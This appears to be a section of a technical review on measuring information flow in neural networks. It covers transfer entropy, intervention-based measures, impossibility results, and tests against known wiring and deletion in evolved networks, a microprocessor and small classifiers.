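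These transfer entropies condition on 16 past states of the target. When Lizier and Prokopenko conditioned instead on the other neighbour and the one past state that directly affects the next, transfer entropy rose to 0.521 bits, almost exactly the causal flow. Transfer entropy therefore approximates causal effect when it conditions on the shortest sufficient history, but becomes a predictive measure when the history is long. In a network without time steps, the causal version of the measure conditions only on the unit's other inputs.

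The approximation works only if the recordings include the combinations of conditions that reveal a cause's effect. Lizier and Prokopenko give the example of a short circuit that starts a fire only near flammable material, when other things can also start fires. If the recordings never include the short circuit near such material without another trigger present, transfer entropy can't reveal that the short circuit starts fires. They also found substantial transfer entropy to a target cell from a cell two places away, even though that cell can't affect the target within one step. They advise establishing the causal sources first and then measuring transfer from those sources alone. In a trained network, the wiring already identifies the causal sources.

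This distinction explains why the two quantities differ, but it doesn't answer the objection from James and colleagues. Lizier and Prokopenko account for a target's uncertainty by adding the sources one at a time, and they say the order is arbitrary. In an XOR gate, the order determines which source is credited with the bit, whether one calls the bit transfer or effect.

### Objections to measures that intervene

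Janzing and colleagues object that Ay and Polani's flow depends on how a unit's inputs came to be related. Suppose that $Y$ is the XOR of $X$ and $Z$, where $Z$ is a random bit and $X$ is a copy of it that is wrong one time in a hundred. Forcing $Z$ to a value leaves $X$ almost constant, so the flow from $X$ to $Y$ with $Z$ imposed is only 0.08 bits. If instead $X$ is the random bit and $Z$ is the imperfect copy, forcing $Z$ doesn't affect $X$, and the flow is a full bit. The three variables have the same joint distribution in both cases, and $Y$ responds to its inputs in the same way.

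This difference may matter to an analyst who plans to intervene on $Z$, but it is a nuisance to someone ranking the connections into $Y$, because the result depends on wiring elsewhere. Imposing nothing doesn't help, since the flow is then zero in both cases. Arrow strength, which Janzing and colleagues designed to ignore upstream wiring, is 1 bit in both.

Janzing and colleagues also proved how arrow strength relates to the passive measure. When $Y$ has inputs $X$ and $Z$,

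$$\mathfrak{C}_{X\to Y} = I(X;Y\mid Z) + D\big(P(Y\mid Z)\,\|\,P_{\text{cut}}(Y\mid Z)\big).$$

The second term is never negative, and it is zero when the inputs are independent. In the XOR example the conditional mutual information is 0.08 bits, and the second term provides the other 0.92. Positive conditional mutual information shows that a connection matters, but a small value may only mean that the inputs are correlated, as they usually are in a trained network.

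*Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (Ay, 2020) proposes a new definition that addresses part of the difficulty. Suppose that $Y$ copies $Z$ and ignores $X$, but $X$ always equals $Z$. The information that the two inputs jointly provide about $Y$ is $I(X;Y) + I(Z;Y\mid X) = 1 + 0$ bits, which attributes the whole bit to $X$ even though $Y$ ignores it. Ay's definition merges values of $X$ that give the same output as each other for every value of $Z$. Here all values of $X$ merge, so $X$ receives 0 bits and $Z$ receives 1. The new measure also equals 1 bit when two units copy each other at every step, a case in which transfer entropy is zero.

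Ay's parts still add up to the ordinary mutual information, which limits what they can show. If $X$ equals $Z$ and $Y$ is their XOR, $Y$ is always 0, so the decomposition assigns zero to both inputs. If $X$ and $Z$ are independent, it assigns the XOR gate's one bit to whichever input comes second in the sum.

### What recordings cannot distinguish

M-information flow avoids part of the attribution problem by testing only whether a connection carries information about a chosen message $M$. In *How else can we define Information Flow in Neural Circuits?*, Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover examine how closely such a measure can match actual influence. They return to the network that sends $M\oplus R$ and $R$ along separate wires, where $R$ is now generated by a unit $C$ that never receives $M$.

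No signal reaching $C$ carries M-information flow, but the wire that takes $R$ out of $C$ does. Venkatesh and colleagues call a unit like $C$, with flow out but none in, an orphan. The signals at each step, taken together, never contain more information about $M$ than those at the step before, so $C$ hasn't created any. But they point out that M-information flow obeys no conservation law. An analyst therefore can't add up the flows through a network, or look for its narrowest point, as one would with water in pipes.

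One way to remove orphans is to trace paths backwards from the output and discard those that don't reach an input carrying $M$, but this pruning can discard the wrong path. In a second system, $M\oplus R$ travels to the output through a relay. Another unit receives $M$ and $R$ and passes them on as a bundle to a unit that forwards only $R$. While the bundle is in transit, $M\oplus R$ carries no M-information flow, because on its own it gives no information about $M$, and it adds none to the bundle. Pruning then removes the relay's path and keeps the one that ends in $R$. Venkatesh and colleagues consider this case very unlikely in practice.

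Venkatesh and colleagues then define influence directly, using a counterfactual test. They write each signal as a function $g(M, W)$ of the message $M$ and all the randomness $W$ generated so far. The message influences the signal if, for some fixed value of $W$, changing $M$ changes $g$. By this test, $M$ influences $M\oplus R$ but not $R$. They proved that the test always produces an unbroken path from the input to any unit whose output depends on $M$, and that it never produces orphans.

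Their impossibility theorem concerns passive measures. Any such measure that guarantees an unbroken path will, in some systems, mark connections that $M$ doesn't influence. The proof needs only one small system. A unit that holds $M$ generates $R$ itself and sends $M\oplus R$ through one relay and $R$ through another. The last unit combines the two to recover $M$. The recordings have four equally likely patterns:

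| $M$ | $R$ | Both wires on the first path ($M\oplus R$) | Both wires on the second path ($R$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A passive measure is computed from the joint distribution of $M$ and the wires, with $R$ not included as a separate variable. Swapping the two paths leaves the patterns for $M=0$ unchanged and exchanges the two patterns for $M=1$, which are equally likely. The swap therefore leaves the joint distribution unchanged, so the measure must give both paths the same result. The guarantee requires it to mark at least one path, so it must mark both, including the one that carries only $R$.

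The wiring diagram is also symmetric, so it doesn't help. An analyst has to examine the function the first unit computes or change $M$ while holding $R$ fixed. Both are possible in a trained network, where $R$ would be some part of the input unrelated to $M$.

A passive measure can still avoid these false marks if it gives up the guarantee. The proofs in the same paper imply that plain mutual information never marks a connection that $M$ doesn't influence, but it fails to trace the path whenever a message is split across several signals. A passive measure can also keep the guarantee and err only in unusual systems. Venkatesh and colleagues propose one that conditions on functions of the other signals, so it can use the $R$ in the bundle and ignore the $M$. It restores the path that pruning wrongly removed, but it still has orphans, and searching all possible functions is infeasible in general.

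For artificial networks, where one can rerun the computation, Venkatesh and colleagues recommend the counterfactual definition. However, if a unit sends out $M\oplus R$ and every copy of $R$ then disappears, the signal still counts as influenced by $M$ under this definition, although no later unit can recover anything about $M$ from it. The definition is also harder to apply to some messages than others. An analyst can change one word of a prompt and leave the rest alone, but there is no single way to change whether a photograph shows a cat while keeping everything else fixed.

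### Flow without effect and effect without flow

Even a correct map of where information about $M$ travels needn't predict what happens when someone deletes a unit. Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues (2021), in *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?*, gave M-information flow a size so that they could compare it with the effects of deletion. For a unit $V$ with activation $X(V)$, the size is the largest conditional mutual information over all sets $S$ of units in the same layer:

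$$\mathcal{F}_M(V) = \max_S\, I\big(M; X(V)\mid X(S)\big).$$

For an outgoing connection they multiply this by the absolute value of its weight, a step they describe as heuristic.

Their first counterexample is a unit that carries a great deal of information about $M$ but whose outgoing weights are all zero, so deleting it doesn't change the output. Multiplying the information measure by the weight handles this case, since each of the unit's outgoing connections then scores zero. But this fails if the unit feeds a second unit through a large weight and the second unit's outgoing weights are all zero. The connection between the two units then scores highly even though it has no effect on the output.

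In the second counterexample, a unit with no $M$-information flow affects the output. Its activation $W$ is 0 or −2 with equal probability, independently of $M$, which is a fair bit. A ReLU unit, which outputs its total input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, receives $M + W$. It outputs $M$ when $W$ is 0, and 0 when $W$ is −2. The output therefore behaves like an AND gate and provides 0.31 bits about $M$. Deleting the first unit fixes $W$ at 0, so the output always equals $M$ and provides a full bit, more than three times as much.

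If $M$ were a person's sex or race and the network made hiring decisions, an auditor looking for bias would have no reason to examine $W$. Venkatesh and colleagues concluded that theoretical guarantees about deletion are hard to provide, and used experiments to test how well flows predict its effects.

### Zero or infinity in a deterministic network

The examples so far use bits, but activations are continuous. Bian and Bollt (2025), in *The problem of infinite information flow*, consider a target that is an exact function of the source and the conditioning variables, $Y = f(X,Z)$. They prove that $I(X;Y\mid Z)$ is infinite if $Y$ can still take a continuous range of values once $Z$ is known, for more than a negligible share of $Z$'s values. It is zero if $Z$ already determines $Y$. It is finite and positive only when $Y$ has separate possible values given $Z$, as in a logic gate.

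When learning $X$ fixes $Y$ to unlimited precision, $X$ carries infinite information about $Y$, because each further decimal place adds about 3.3 bits. Bian and Bollt compare two rules, one that keeps only the fractional part of $u+v$ and one that keeps only the fractional part of $100(u+v)$. Someone who knows $u$ and $v$ to two decimal places can locate the result of the first rule to within 0.02 but learns nothing about the result of the second. Transfer entropy is infinite for both rules, although one would expect less information to flow in the second. It can therefore be used to tell whether $u$ informs the result, but not how much.

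The theorem typically applies when an analyst tests for a direct connection by conditioning on all of a unit's other inputs. It still applies to a ReLU unit that outputs zero on most inputs, since a continuous range of positive values on the remaining ones is enough.

Measures that use interventions can also be infinite. Arrow strength is never smaller than the conditional mutual information given the unit's other inputs, so it is infinite whenever that quantity is. M-information flow stays finite if the message is a label with a few possible values, because the flow can't exceed the label's entropy, which is at most 1 bit for a yes-or-no label.

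An earlier paper, *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), shows that in deterministic networks with strictly increasing activation functions, the mutual information between the input and a whole layer is infinite for continuous inputs and constant for inputs from a discrete set. For example, if each layer's exact activations identify each of 1,000 equally likely images, the mutual information is about 10 bits for every layer, before and after training. Earlier researchers had estimated mutual information by sorting activations into bins, and their estimates rose and fell during training. Those changes must have been estimation errors, because the true value did not change.

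#### Adding noise

The usual remedy is to add noise. Take a unit that computes $Y = wX + Z$, where $X$ is Gaussian with a variance of 1 and the analyst knows $Z$. Without noise, $X$ provides infinite information about $Y$ for every weight $w$ except zero. If one adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$,

$$I(X;Y\mid Z) = \tfrac12\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{w^2}{s^2}\right).$$

| Noise $s$ | $w = 1$ | $w = 0.1$ |
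|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 bits | 0.007 bits |
| 0.1 | 3.3 bits | 0.5 bits |
| 0.01 | 6.6 bits | 3.3 bits |

The larger weight always ranks first, but the measured strengths depend on $s$. The connection with weight 1 appears 70 times as strong as the other at the highest noise level and only twice as strong at the lowest. Nothing in the network determines which ratio is right. The difference between the two strengths is more stable at low noise, where it approaches 3.3 bits.

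Even the ranking of connections depends on a common scale. In a network of ReLU units, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by 100 and dividing its outgoing weights by 100 leaves the network's outputs unchanged. If the connection with weight 0.1 leads to such a unit, its weight becomes 10. At $s = 0.1$, its flow then rises from 0.5 to 6.6 bits, exceeding the 3.3 bits of the connection with weight 1.

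Bian and Bollt give an example in which noise makes the mutual information the same for rules that scramble a number by different amounts. Each rule multiplies a number between 0 and 1 by a whole number $d$ and keeps the fractional part. A larger $d$ scrambles the number more. With a uniformly distributed input and uniform noise of width $\varepsilon$, the mutual information is $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ nats for every $d$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this is 6.6 bits whether $d$ is 2 or 100. The mutual information is also the same for a rule that only shifts the number.

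#### Sorting into bins

Bian and Bollt propose bins instead of noise. When the input and output of the multiplication rule are each divided into $L$ equal bins, with $L$ larger than $d$, the mutual information is $\ln L - \ln d$ nats. With 300 bins, it is 7.2 bits for $d = 2$ and 1.6 bits for $d = 100$, so the rule that scrambles more now has the smaller value. The mutual information still grows with the number of bins, but the difference between two rules stays the same.

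They conjecture a general formula for the part that doesn't depend on the bins. They have checked it numerically on examples and sketched a derivation, but have not yet proved it. The formula assumes that the rule nowhere shrinks distances, which excludes the connection with weight 0.1. Where the formula applies, it measures how much a rule sends different inputs to the same output, not how large a weight is. For plain multiplication by $w$, it gives the same value for every weight of 1 or more, because the output spreads out by exactly the amount the formula subtracts.

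Researchers who use bins therefore have to choose how many to use. *Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance* (2026) measured transfer entropy in a cellular automaton whose update rule is a trained neural network, using 4, 8 and 16 bins. The transfer entropy varied with the number of bins, and the main analysis used 8 as a compromise between resolution and the amount of data. According to *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* (2023), estimates for deterministic networks often reflect the geometry of the activations, as measured by the chosen estimator, more than any amount of information.

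The choice of noise level is less arbitrary if the noise is part of the network. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) describes networks that add Gaussian noise to every layer's activations, which makes the mutual information finite and dependent on the weights. If developers trained and run a network without noise, an analyst who studies a noisy version instead has to show that it behaves like the original.

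## Tests on small networks against known wiring and against deletion

Theorists built their counterexamples by hand, so the examples don't show how often such cases arise in networks that have learned a task. To find out, researchers compare a map of flows with the network's actual connections, or delete parts of the network and check whether the parts with the largest flows mattered most. The comparison with known wiring shows how often a measure indicates influence where none is possible. An analyst should know this before using the measure to rank connections.

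### Evolved networks of binary neurons

After calculating the errors in transfer entropy for single logic gates, Tehrani-Saleh and Adami asked how often the gates that produce these errors occur in networks that perform a useful task. They used Markov Brains, networks whose neurons are either 0 or 1 and update in steps through two-input gates. A genetic algorithm evolved the gates and wiring over 10,000 generations by copying the best performers with random mutations.

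The tests use two tasks. In motion detection, two light sensors report on or off at two successive moments, and the network must classify the 16 possible patterns as movement one way, movement the other way or neither. In sound localization, a sound reaches two "ears" at slightly different times, and the network must switch on one of five outputs to indicate the angle. For each task, 100 evolutionary runs were carried out, which produced 98 perfect motion detectors and 71 perfect sound locators.

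To estimate the errors, they deleted each gate in turn, kept those whose loss hurt performance, and added up the known error for each type of gate. By this estimate, transfer entropy should attribute 3.31 bits correctly and get 1.33 wrong in the average motion detector, and attribute 3.95 correctly and get 2.39 wrong in the average sound locator. The calculation assumes that every gate receives independent fair bits, which is not true inside a working network, so they also tested transfer entropy on recordings.

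That test required a list of which neurons influence which. The wiring alone doesn't provide one, because an input can have a connection that never makes a difference. A gate may have a constant output, and several gates can feed the same neuron, which fires if any of them does. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami computed each neuron's next state for all 65,536 states of the 16 neurons and kept only the connections that could change the result.

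They then presented every possible input and recorded four successive states per trial, which gave 64 snapshots of each motion detector and 20 of each sound locator. They computed transfer entropy for every pair of neurons, using one step of history, and counted any value above zero as a reported link. The last row of the table follows from their averages.

| Per network | Motion detection | Sound localization |
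|---|---|---|
| Real links reported (hits) | 6.8 | 10.1 |
| False links reported (false alarms) | 19.0 | 45.1 |
| Hit rate | 73.1% | 78.7% |
| False-alarm rate | 7.7% | 18.5% |
| Share of reported links that were real | 26% | 18% |

False links outnumber real ones almost three to one among the detected links, even though the false-alarm rate is only 7.7%, because most pairs of neurons have no link. A motion detector has 16 neurons, which make 256 ordered pairs, counting each neuron with itself. About 9 of these pairs have a link, and the hit rate is the share of those that are detected. The false-alarm rate is the share of the remaining 247 or so that are wrongly detected as links, so a rate of 7.7% produces about 19 false links.

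The last row matters most to someone reading the map, who sees only the reported links. A pair picked at random is a real link about 4% of the time in a motion detector and 5% of the time in a sound locator. Transfer entropy does considerably better, but roughly three out of four links it reports are wrong for the motion detector, and four out of five for the sound locator.

The same arithmetic applies to finding a small circuit in a large model. Suppose 1,000 of a million candidate connections matter for some behaviour, and a measure has the same true-positive and false-positive rates as in the motion detectors. Its results would include about 730 of the connections that matter and 77,000 that don't.

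Some of the reported links ran backwards, from a neuron to one that feeds it. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami explain that repeating signals can produce such accidental correlations. Suppose a sensor repeats the pattern 1, 0, 0 and a second neuron copies it one step later. When the sensor is at 0, its next state could be 0 or 1, but it can be predicted from the copy, which holds the sensor's previous state. Transfer entropy from the copy to the sensor is then 0.67 bits, the same as in the true direction, from the sensor to the copy.

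Using two steps of the sensor's own history would remove this false link. But Tehrani-Saleh and Adami point out that longer histories also cause more misses unless the analyst has more data. Further trials would add no new data here, because the networks are deterministic and the recordings already cover every input. The misses come mostly from gates such as XOR.

In *Information Fragmentation, Encryption and Information Flow in Complex Biological Networks*, Bohm, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2022) dealt with XOR by testing sets of neurons instead of pairs. For each neuron, they searched for the smallest sets whose previous states predict its state perfectly. In one memory task, the network read one bit per step and had to repeat the bits from 1, 3, 5, 7 and 8 steps earlier. A hundred of their 250 evolutionary runs produced networks that performed perfectly.

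In one of these networks, two memory neurons together predicted the output with the longest delay, though neither alone gave any information about it. One held the XOR of two successive input bits, and the other held the later bit. XORing the two recovered the earlier bit. In effect, the network delayed a bit by encrypting it and decrypting it one step later. This description is closer to an explanation than a list of strengths, because it identifies what each neuron holds.

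The search covers 8,192 sets for a network with a few inputs and memory neurons, and Bohm and colleagues say that computing power limits the method to small networks. The method also cannot always identify the cause. In a network that had evolved to catch or avoid falling blocks, two different sets predicted the same memory neuron perfectly, and the wiring allowed either set to be the cause. Someone with access to the network could find out which one was by changing one of the neurons without changing the others.

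### A microprocessor as a test case

Evolved networks are small enough that an analyst can work out what they do. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a larger system that engineers already understand. They simulated this processor, which was used in the Apple I computer, as it started up three video games, and could read the state of all 3,510 transistors at every moment.

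To apply Granger causality, Jonas and Kording averaged the switching activity within five regions of the chip, much as an electrode averages over nearby neurons. They then tested each pair of regions, controlling for the others. The method correctly found that the decoders, which interpret instructions, influence the status bits, and that the registers influence the accumulator. But when the chip ran Donkey Kong, the method also indicated communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and when it ran Pitfall, the method missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Jonas and Kording concluded that such maps gave them only limited insight into how the processor works.

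Five regions are too few for a meaningful error rate. *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series* (Wang and Kording, 2022) tested single transistors of the same chip. To find the true links, Wang and Kording forced each transistor to a different state and listed the others that changed within half a clock cycle. In one stretch of the recording, about 300 of 36,000 pairs were true links. The table gives their average results for Donkey Kong.

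| Method | Chance of ranking a real link above a false one | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| Mutual information | 0.86 | 0.13 |
| Granger causality | 0.81 | 0.13 |
| Trained transformer | 0.97 | 0.48 |

The middle column shows the usual score for such tests, which makes every method look good. Average precision is more demanding. At each real link in the ranked list of pairs, we take the share of pairs up to that point that are real links, then average these shares. On this score, Granger causality did no better than plain correlation, even though correlation has no direction and so scores each real link and its reverse the same.

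The transformer did much better because Wang and Kording had trained it to recognise causal links using thousands of solved examples from half of the transistors. They tested it on the other half, and it did about as well on two games it had not seen. Anyone who can intervene on a neural network could generate solved examples in the same way. The trained estimator would then reduce the number of runs needed, but training it would first require enough interventions. In a separate test on simulated brain scans, the transformer did worse when the dynamics differed greatly from those in its training simulations.

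Wang and Kording also found that wiring is an imperfect standard. Disturbing one transistor affected many others at one moment and only a few at another. Disturbing a different transistor had no effect on the others, although it was connected to them. A trained network behaves the same way. When an example leaves a ReLU unit switched off, small changes to the unit's inputs don't affect its output, however large the weights.

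### Fully connected networks

Markov Brains and microprocessors have sparse wiring, but a fully connected network has every possible link between layers, so the test is whether a measure shows how much each link matters. *Neuroevolution gives rise to more focused information transfer compared to backpropagation* (Hintze and Adami, 2022) studied this in recurrent networks, which feed their activations back to themselves at the next step. Each network had 16 recurrent units and had to recognise a block as large or small, bright or dark, and left or right, after seeing it for two of four time steps.

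They trained 50 networks by backpropagation, the usual method, which adjusts all weights together to reduce the error. They evolved another 50 with a genetic algorithm that changes a few weights at a time. All 100 networks solved the task perfectly. They measured each connection's importance by adding random offsets of increasing size to its weight and recording the average loss of performance.

Transfer entropy between two units did not correlate with the importance of the weight connecting them. Hintze and Adami thought groups of units might carry the information jointly, so they also measured transfer entropy into one unit from sets of 2 to 15 other units, and added noise to all the connections involved. They found no correlation at any set size with either training method.

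For the large sets, the small number of recordings may explain this. The 24 possible inputs last four steps each, which gives at most 96 snapshots. The states of a dozen binary units can distinguish nearly all of these, and a source that identifies the exact snapshot predicts the target's next state whatever the weights are. The reason must be different for single pairs. Most of the units may carry overlapping information about the same block, so that one unit predicts another even when the weight between them is small. Hintze and Adami also reduced each activation to whether it was above or below its median, which discards most of the information about its size.

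On average, transfer entropy differed between the evolved networks and those trained with backpropagation. It rose faster with the number of source units in the evolved networks, and transfer entropy per source unit was highest for sets of three units in the evolved networks and sets of two in the backpropagation networks. The evolved networks also lost less performance when noise affected many weights at once. Transfer entropy can therefore describe how two populations of networks differ even if it does not identify which connections matter in any one network.

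In the thesis *Using Transfer Entropy to Understand Information Flow and Connectivity in Neural Networks*, Bowen Zheng (2022) found that transfer entropy matched the directed wiring of a network whose units behave much like ReLU units. In a network of spiking neurons with balanced excitation and inhibition, a connection between two neurons did not predict any flow between them. When that network had clusters, however, transfer entropy calculated from samples of neurons in each cluster gave the correct direction between clusters. Larger components may therefore be easier to map than single units, but the map would be less detailed.

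### Pruning connections that carry bias

Venkatesh and colleagues tested whether a passive measure of information flow predicts the effect of an intervention. Their theory did not guarantee that it would, since they had already found cases in which the flow did not match the effect. In each network, they measured the flow of information about the correct label, which the network needs for accuracy, and the flow of information about a protected attribute such as a person's sex, which can make the network's decisions unfair.

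They estimated the flows with classifiers. If a classifier can guess a balanced yes-or-no attribute $M$ from some activations $X$ with accuracy $a$, a standard result called Fano's inequality gives

$$I(M;X)\ \geq\ 1 - H_b(1-a),\qquad H_b(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

An accuracy of 90% implies at least 0.53 bits, and 75% implies at least 0.19. They estimated conditional mutual information by subtracting the estimate for the conditioning units alone from the estimate for all the units. The difference between two lower bounds isn't itself a lower bound. They set negative differences to zero.

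The simplest test used synthetic data with three input features, only two of which carried the protected attribute. The correct label was independent of the attribute. Venkatesh and colleagues trained 100 networks with three hidden units each, from different random starting weights. The largest flows about the attribute started at the two biased features, and the largest flows about the label started at the unbiased one, as one would hope.

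They then gradually reduced the weights of the units or connections with the highest ratio of attribute flow to label flow. They measured bias by how accurately one could guess the attribute from the network's answer. On average, bias fell by almost 10 percentage points, while the network's accuracy fell by only 2. When they reversed the ranking and pruned the parts with the most label flow relative to attribute flow, bias rose. In a network trained on census data, pruning at random gave results between the two. The flows are therefore useful for choosing where to intervene, at least in networks of this size.

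They also cut each connection completely, one at a time, and correlated its flow with the resulting drop. A positive number in the table means that cutting connections with larger flows did more damage. Each entry lists the layers of connections from first to last, but the digit network's list starts after its first hidden layer.

| Network | Label flow and lost accuracy | Attribute flow and lost bias |
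|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data, 3 hidden units | 0.35, 0.20 | 0.47, 0.03 |
| Census data, 3 hidden units | 0.77, 0.11 | 0.52, 0.18 |
| Census data, two hidden layers of 3 | 0.57, 0.51, 0.04 | 0.62, 0.48, 0.10 |
| Handwritten digits, five hidden layers of 6 | 0.12, 0.19, 0.11, 0.02, −0.03 | 0.04, 0.09, 0.04, −0.03, −0.12 |

The best correlation, 0.77, accounts for about 59% of the variation in damage, but the best in the digit network accounts for less than 4%. Correlations are also low in the last layer of every network. Venkatesh and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. The networks have two output units for the same yes-or-no answer, so cutting a connection to one leaves the other intact.

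They suggest a similar reason for the poor result on digits, that a single cut hardly affects such a large network. But for speed, they also switched to an estimator that treats the activations as Gaussian and calculates information from correlations. This estimator had given erratic results on their own synthetic data, where the relationships are nonlinear. The experiment can't separate the effect of network size from that of the estimator.

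Even in the digit network, pruning groups of units or connections by their flow ratios reduced bias with a moderate loss of accuracy, although the groups had to be larger. A flow map might be good enough for choosing a region to edit but unreliable for any single connection in it.

Some of the correlation in the smaller networks could come from the weights alone, because a connection's flow includes its weight by definition, and cutting a connection with a large weight is likely to do more damage, whatever it carries. This doesn't affect the results for pruning whole units, where the ranking doesn't use weights, and in the census networks pruning units worked better than pruning connections. The correlations also pool the connections of all 100 networks, so they don't show how well flow ranks the connections within one network, which is the ranking an analyst would use.

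### Relay information

A deletion test on groups of units requires a measure for groups. Hintze and Adami (2023), in *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed one for networks with a single hidden layer. They divide the hidden units into a set $Y_R$ and the remainder $Y_0$, and define the relay information of $Y_R$ as

$$I_R = I(L;A\mid Y_0) - I(L;A\mid Y_0,Y_R),$$

where $L$ is the correct label of the input and $A$ is the network's answer. The hidden layer as a whole determines the answer, so with exact activations the last term is zero. Relay information is then whatever connection between label and answer remains once the other hidden units are known, and it must pass through $Y_R$. A unit that carries information about the label but has no outgoing weights scores zero, since the other units already determine the answer. A unit with an exact copy elsewhere in the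 layer also scores zero on its own.

Twenty hidden units form about a million sets. To avoid testing them all, Hintze and Adami start with every unit in $Y_R$, calculate how much information moving each one to $Y_0$ would lose, move the one that loses the least, and repeat. This takes 210 calculations and about 30 seconds on a desktop computer, compared with 24 hours for all the sets. When they tested all the sets, fewer than 0.9% had more information than the set of the same size they had found with the shortcut.

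They give a proof that the shortcut works when information isn't redundant. Removing two units always loses at least as much information as removing either alone, so no pair can lose less than the single unit whose removal loses the least. But that argument doesn't cover synergy. Suppose two units jointly carry 1 bit as an XOR, and two others carry 0.9 bits each. The shortcut first removes one of the 0.9-bit units, because that loses less than removing either XOR unit, and then removes the other for the same reason. The total loss is 1.8 bits, whereas removing the XOR pair would have lost only 1 bit.

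To test the method on a network where they knew which hidden units handled each digit, Hintze and Adami trained ten small networks, each with two hidden units, to recognise one handwritten digit each, and joined them into a network with 20 hidden units. The method correctly identified the pair responsible for each digit. They also trained an ordinary network with 20 hidden units on all ten digits at once. In that network, the information about each digit was spread over many units, and many of the units that relayed information were not essential, which suggests that they duplicated one another.

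Hintze and Adami then deleted sets of units by fixing their activations at zero. Relay information explained at least 75% of the variance in the damage for each digit in the composite network, and at least 45% in the ordinary one. Larger sets carry more information and deleting them does more damage, so the regression also included set size as a predictor. They found that set size had a much weaker influence than relay information, although it may account for some of the explained variance.

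These figures are higher than most of the correlations from the pruning experiments would imply, but the designs differ. Hintze and Adami deleted sets of all sizes in a single layer, so the damage varied widely, whereas Venkatesh and colleagues cut one connection at a time, which usually does little damage. The composite network also has an advantage that trained networks lack, since each of its parts had to learn its digit with only two units and could not rely on the other parts. The 45% from the ordinary network is the better guide to what to expect elsewhere, but it comes from one small network on one task.

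### When deletion misleads

The weaker result in the ordinary network could reflect a limitation of relay information or of the deletion test. When two units duplicate each other, deleting either one alone does no damage, so a measure that correctly gives both a large flow appears to be wrong.

Jonas and Kording deleted every transistor of the microprocessor, one at a time. Deleting any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games from starting, and deleting any one of another 1,565 had no effect on any game. Deleting any one of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two games. Some of these belong to general-purpose parts, such as adders, that one game happened to need while starting up, but a researcher who didn't know the chip might conclude that they were "Donkey Kong transistors".

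In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) evolved a small network that played Space Invaders moderately well, with an average score of 337 against 148 for random play. Deleting one of its neurons, neuron 0, made almost no difference. Cutting only the connection from neuron 0 to itself did more damage than any other single deletion, even though deleting the neuron also removes that connection. Fakhar and Hilgetag trace the most important contributions in the network to connections by which two neurons inhibit themselves and each other. Apparently the network could play without neuron 0, but played worse when neuron 0 was active and could not inhibit itself.

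Their remedy is to delete units in combination and give each a Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. If $v(S)$ is the score when only the units in $S$ are intact, the Shapley value of unit $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \text{average over all orderings of }\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where $S$ contains the units that come before $i$ in the ordering. The values of all the units add up to the score of the intact network. By this method, neuron 0 was the most important in the network. Fakhar and Hilgetag estimated the values from 1,000 random orderings, since testing every combination quickly becomes impossible.

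A unit's Shapley value doesn't show why the unit matters. Suppose a network scores 1 point if at least one of two identical units is intact. Deleting one leaves the score unchanged, but each has a Shapley value of ½. If the network instead needs both units, deleting either reduces the score to 0, and each again has a value of ½. Telling these cases apart requires looking at pairs of units. Fakhar and Hilgetag did this and found several pairs in which deleting the second unit restored performance that deleting the first had reduced.

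Combined deletions would be a better standard for flow measures, but the two could still disagree. In *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* (2024), Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues used deletions at several sites in toy examples and artificial networks to test whether a unit's activity reliably indicates its contribution. They reported that later processing in the network can make activity a poor guide to contribution. A passive measure computed from the activity of two units doesn't capture that later processing.

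### From small networks to large ones

In a network with three hidden units, almost any deletion noticeably damages the output, so a measure has clear effects to predict. Larger networks can have more redundancy, so most single deletions change the output very little, and such small differences are hard to rank by any method. The fall in correlation from the census networks to the digit network is consistent with this explanation, although the change of estimator makes the comparison uncertain.

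Computing time is another obstacle, because M-information flow requires a search over sets of units. Even for the synthetic data, Venkatesh and colleagues needed eleven and a half hours to train and analyse the 100 networks with the more careful estimator. The Gaussian shortcut took under two minutes but failed on those data.

Hintze and Adami estimate that their shortcut could analyse a hidden layer of 1,000 units within 24 hours. The estimate assumes that each calculation takes no longer than it does for 20 units, and it doesn't address whether there would be enough data. Even 20 binary units have far more possible joint states than the 60,000 training images could cover. The method still worked because training had pushed the hidden layer into about ten groups of states, one per digit, so that its entropy was only 3.32 bits. A language model's output covers tens of thousands of possible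 next words, and there is no reason to expect its activations to fall into so few groups.

Tests on larger networks therefore need a standard other than the damage from single deletions. Transformers with known circuits come closer to providing one, because an analyst can compare an information-flow map with the whole circuit.

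## Transfer entropy measured in trained image and language networks

Unlike Markov Brains and recurrent networks, an image classifier computes each layer only once, so its units have no past states. Applying transfer entropy to such a network therefore requires a substitute for time. Researchers have used layer depth, the position of each token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, the order of the inputs, and training steps.

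### What can stand in for time

| Stand-in for time | The target's own past | What transfer entropy from X to Y measures |
|---|---|---|
| Layer depth | Y one layer earlier, if there is such a thing | What X adds to a prediction of Y at the next layer |
| Token position | Y at the previous token | What X at one token adds to a prediction of Y at the next |
| Successive inputs | Y on the previous input | What X's response to one input adds to a prediction of Y's response to the next |
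| Training steps | Y before the latest change to the weights | What X adds to a prediction of how Y will change in training |

#### Layer depth

Depth follows the order in which the network computes. Mechanistic Validity's *C03 — Transfer Entropy*, a web page on methods for studying circuits, defines the transfer entropy from a component $X$ in layer $\ell$ to a component $Y$ that is $k$ layers further on as

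$$T_{X\to Y} = I\big(X_\ell;\, Y_{\ell+k}\,\big|\, Y_{\ell+k-1}\big).$$

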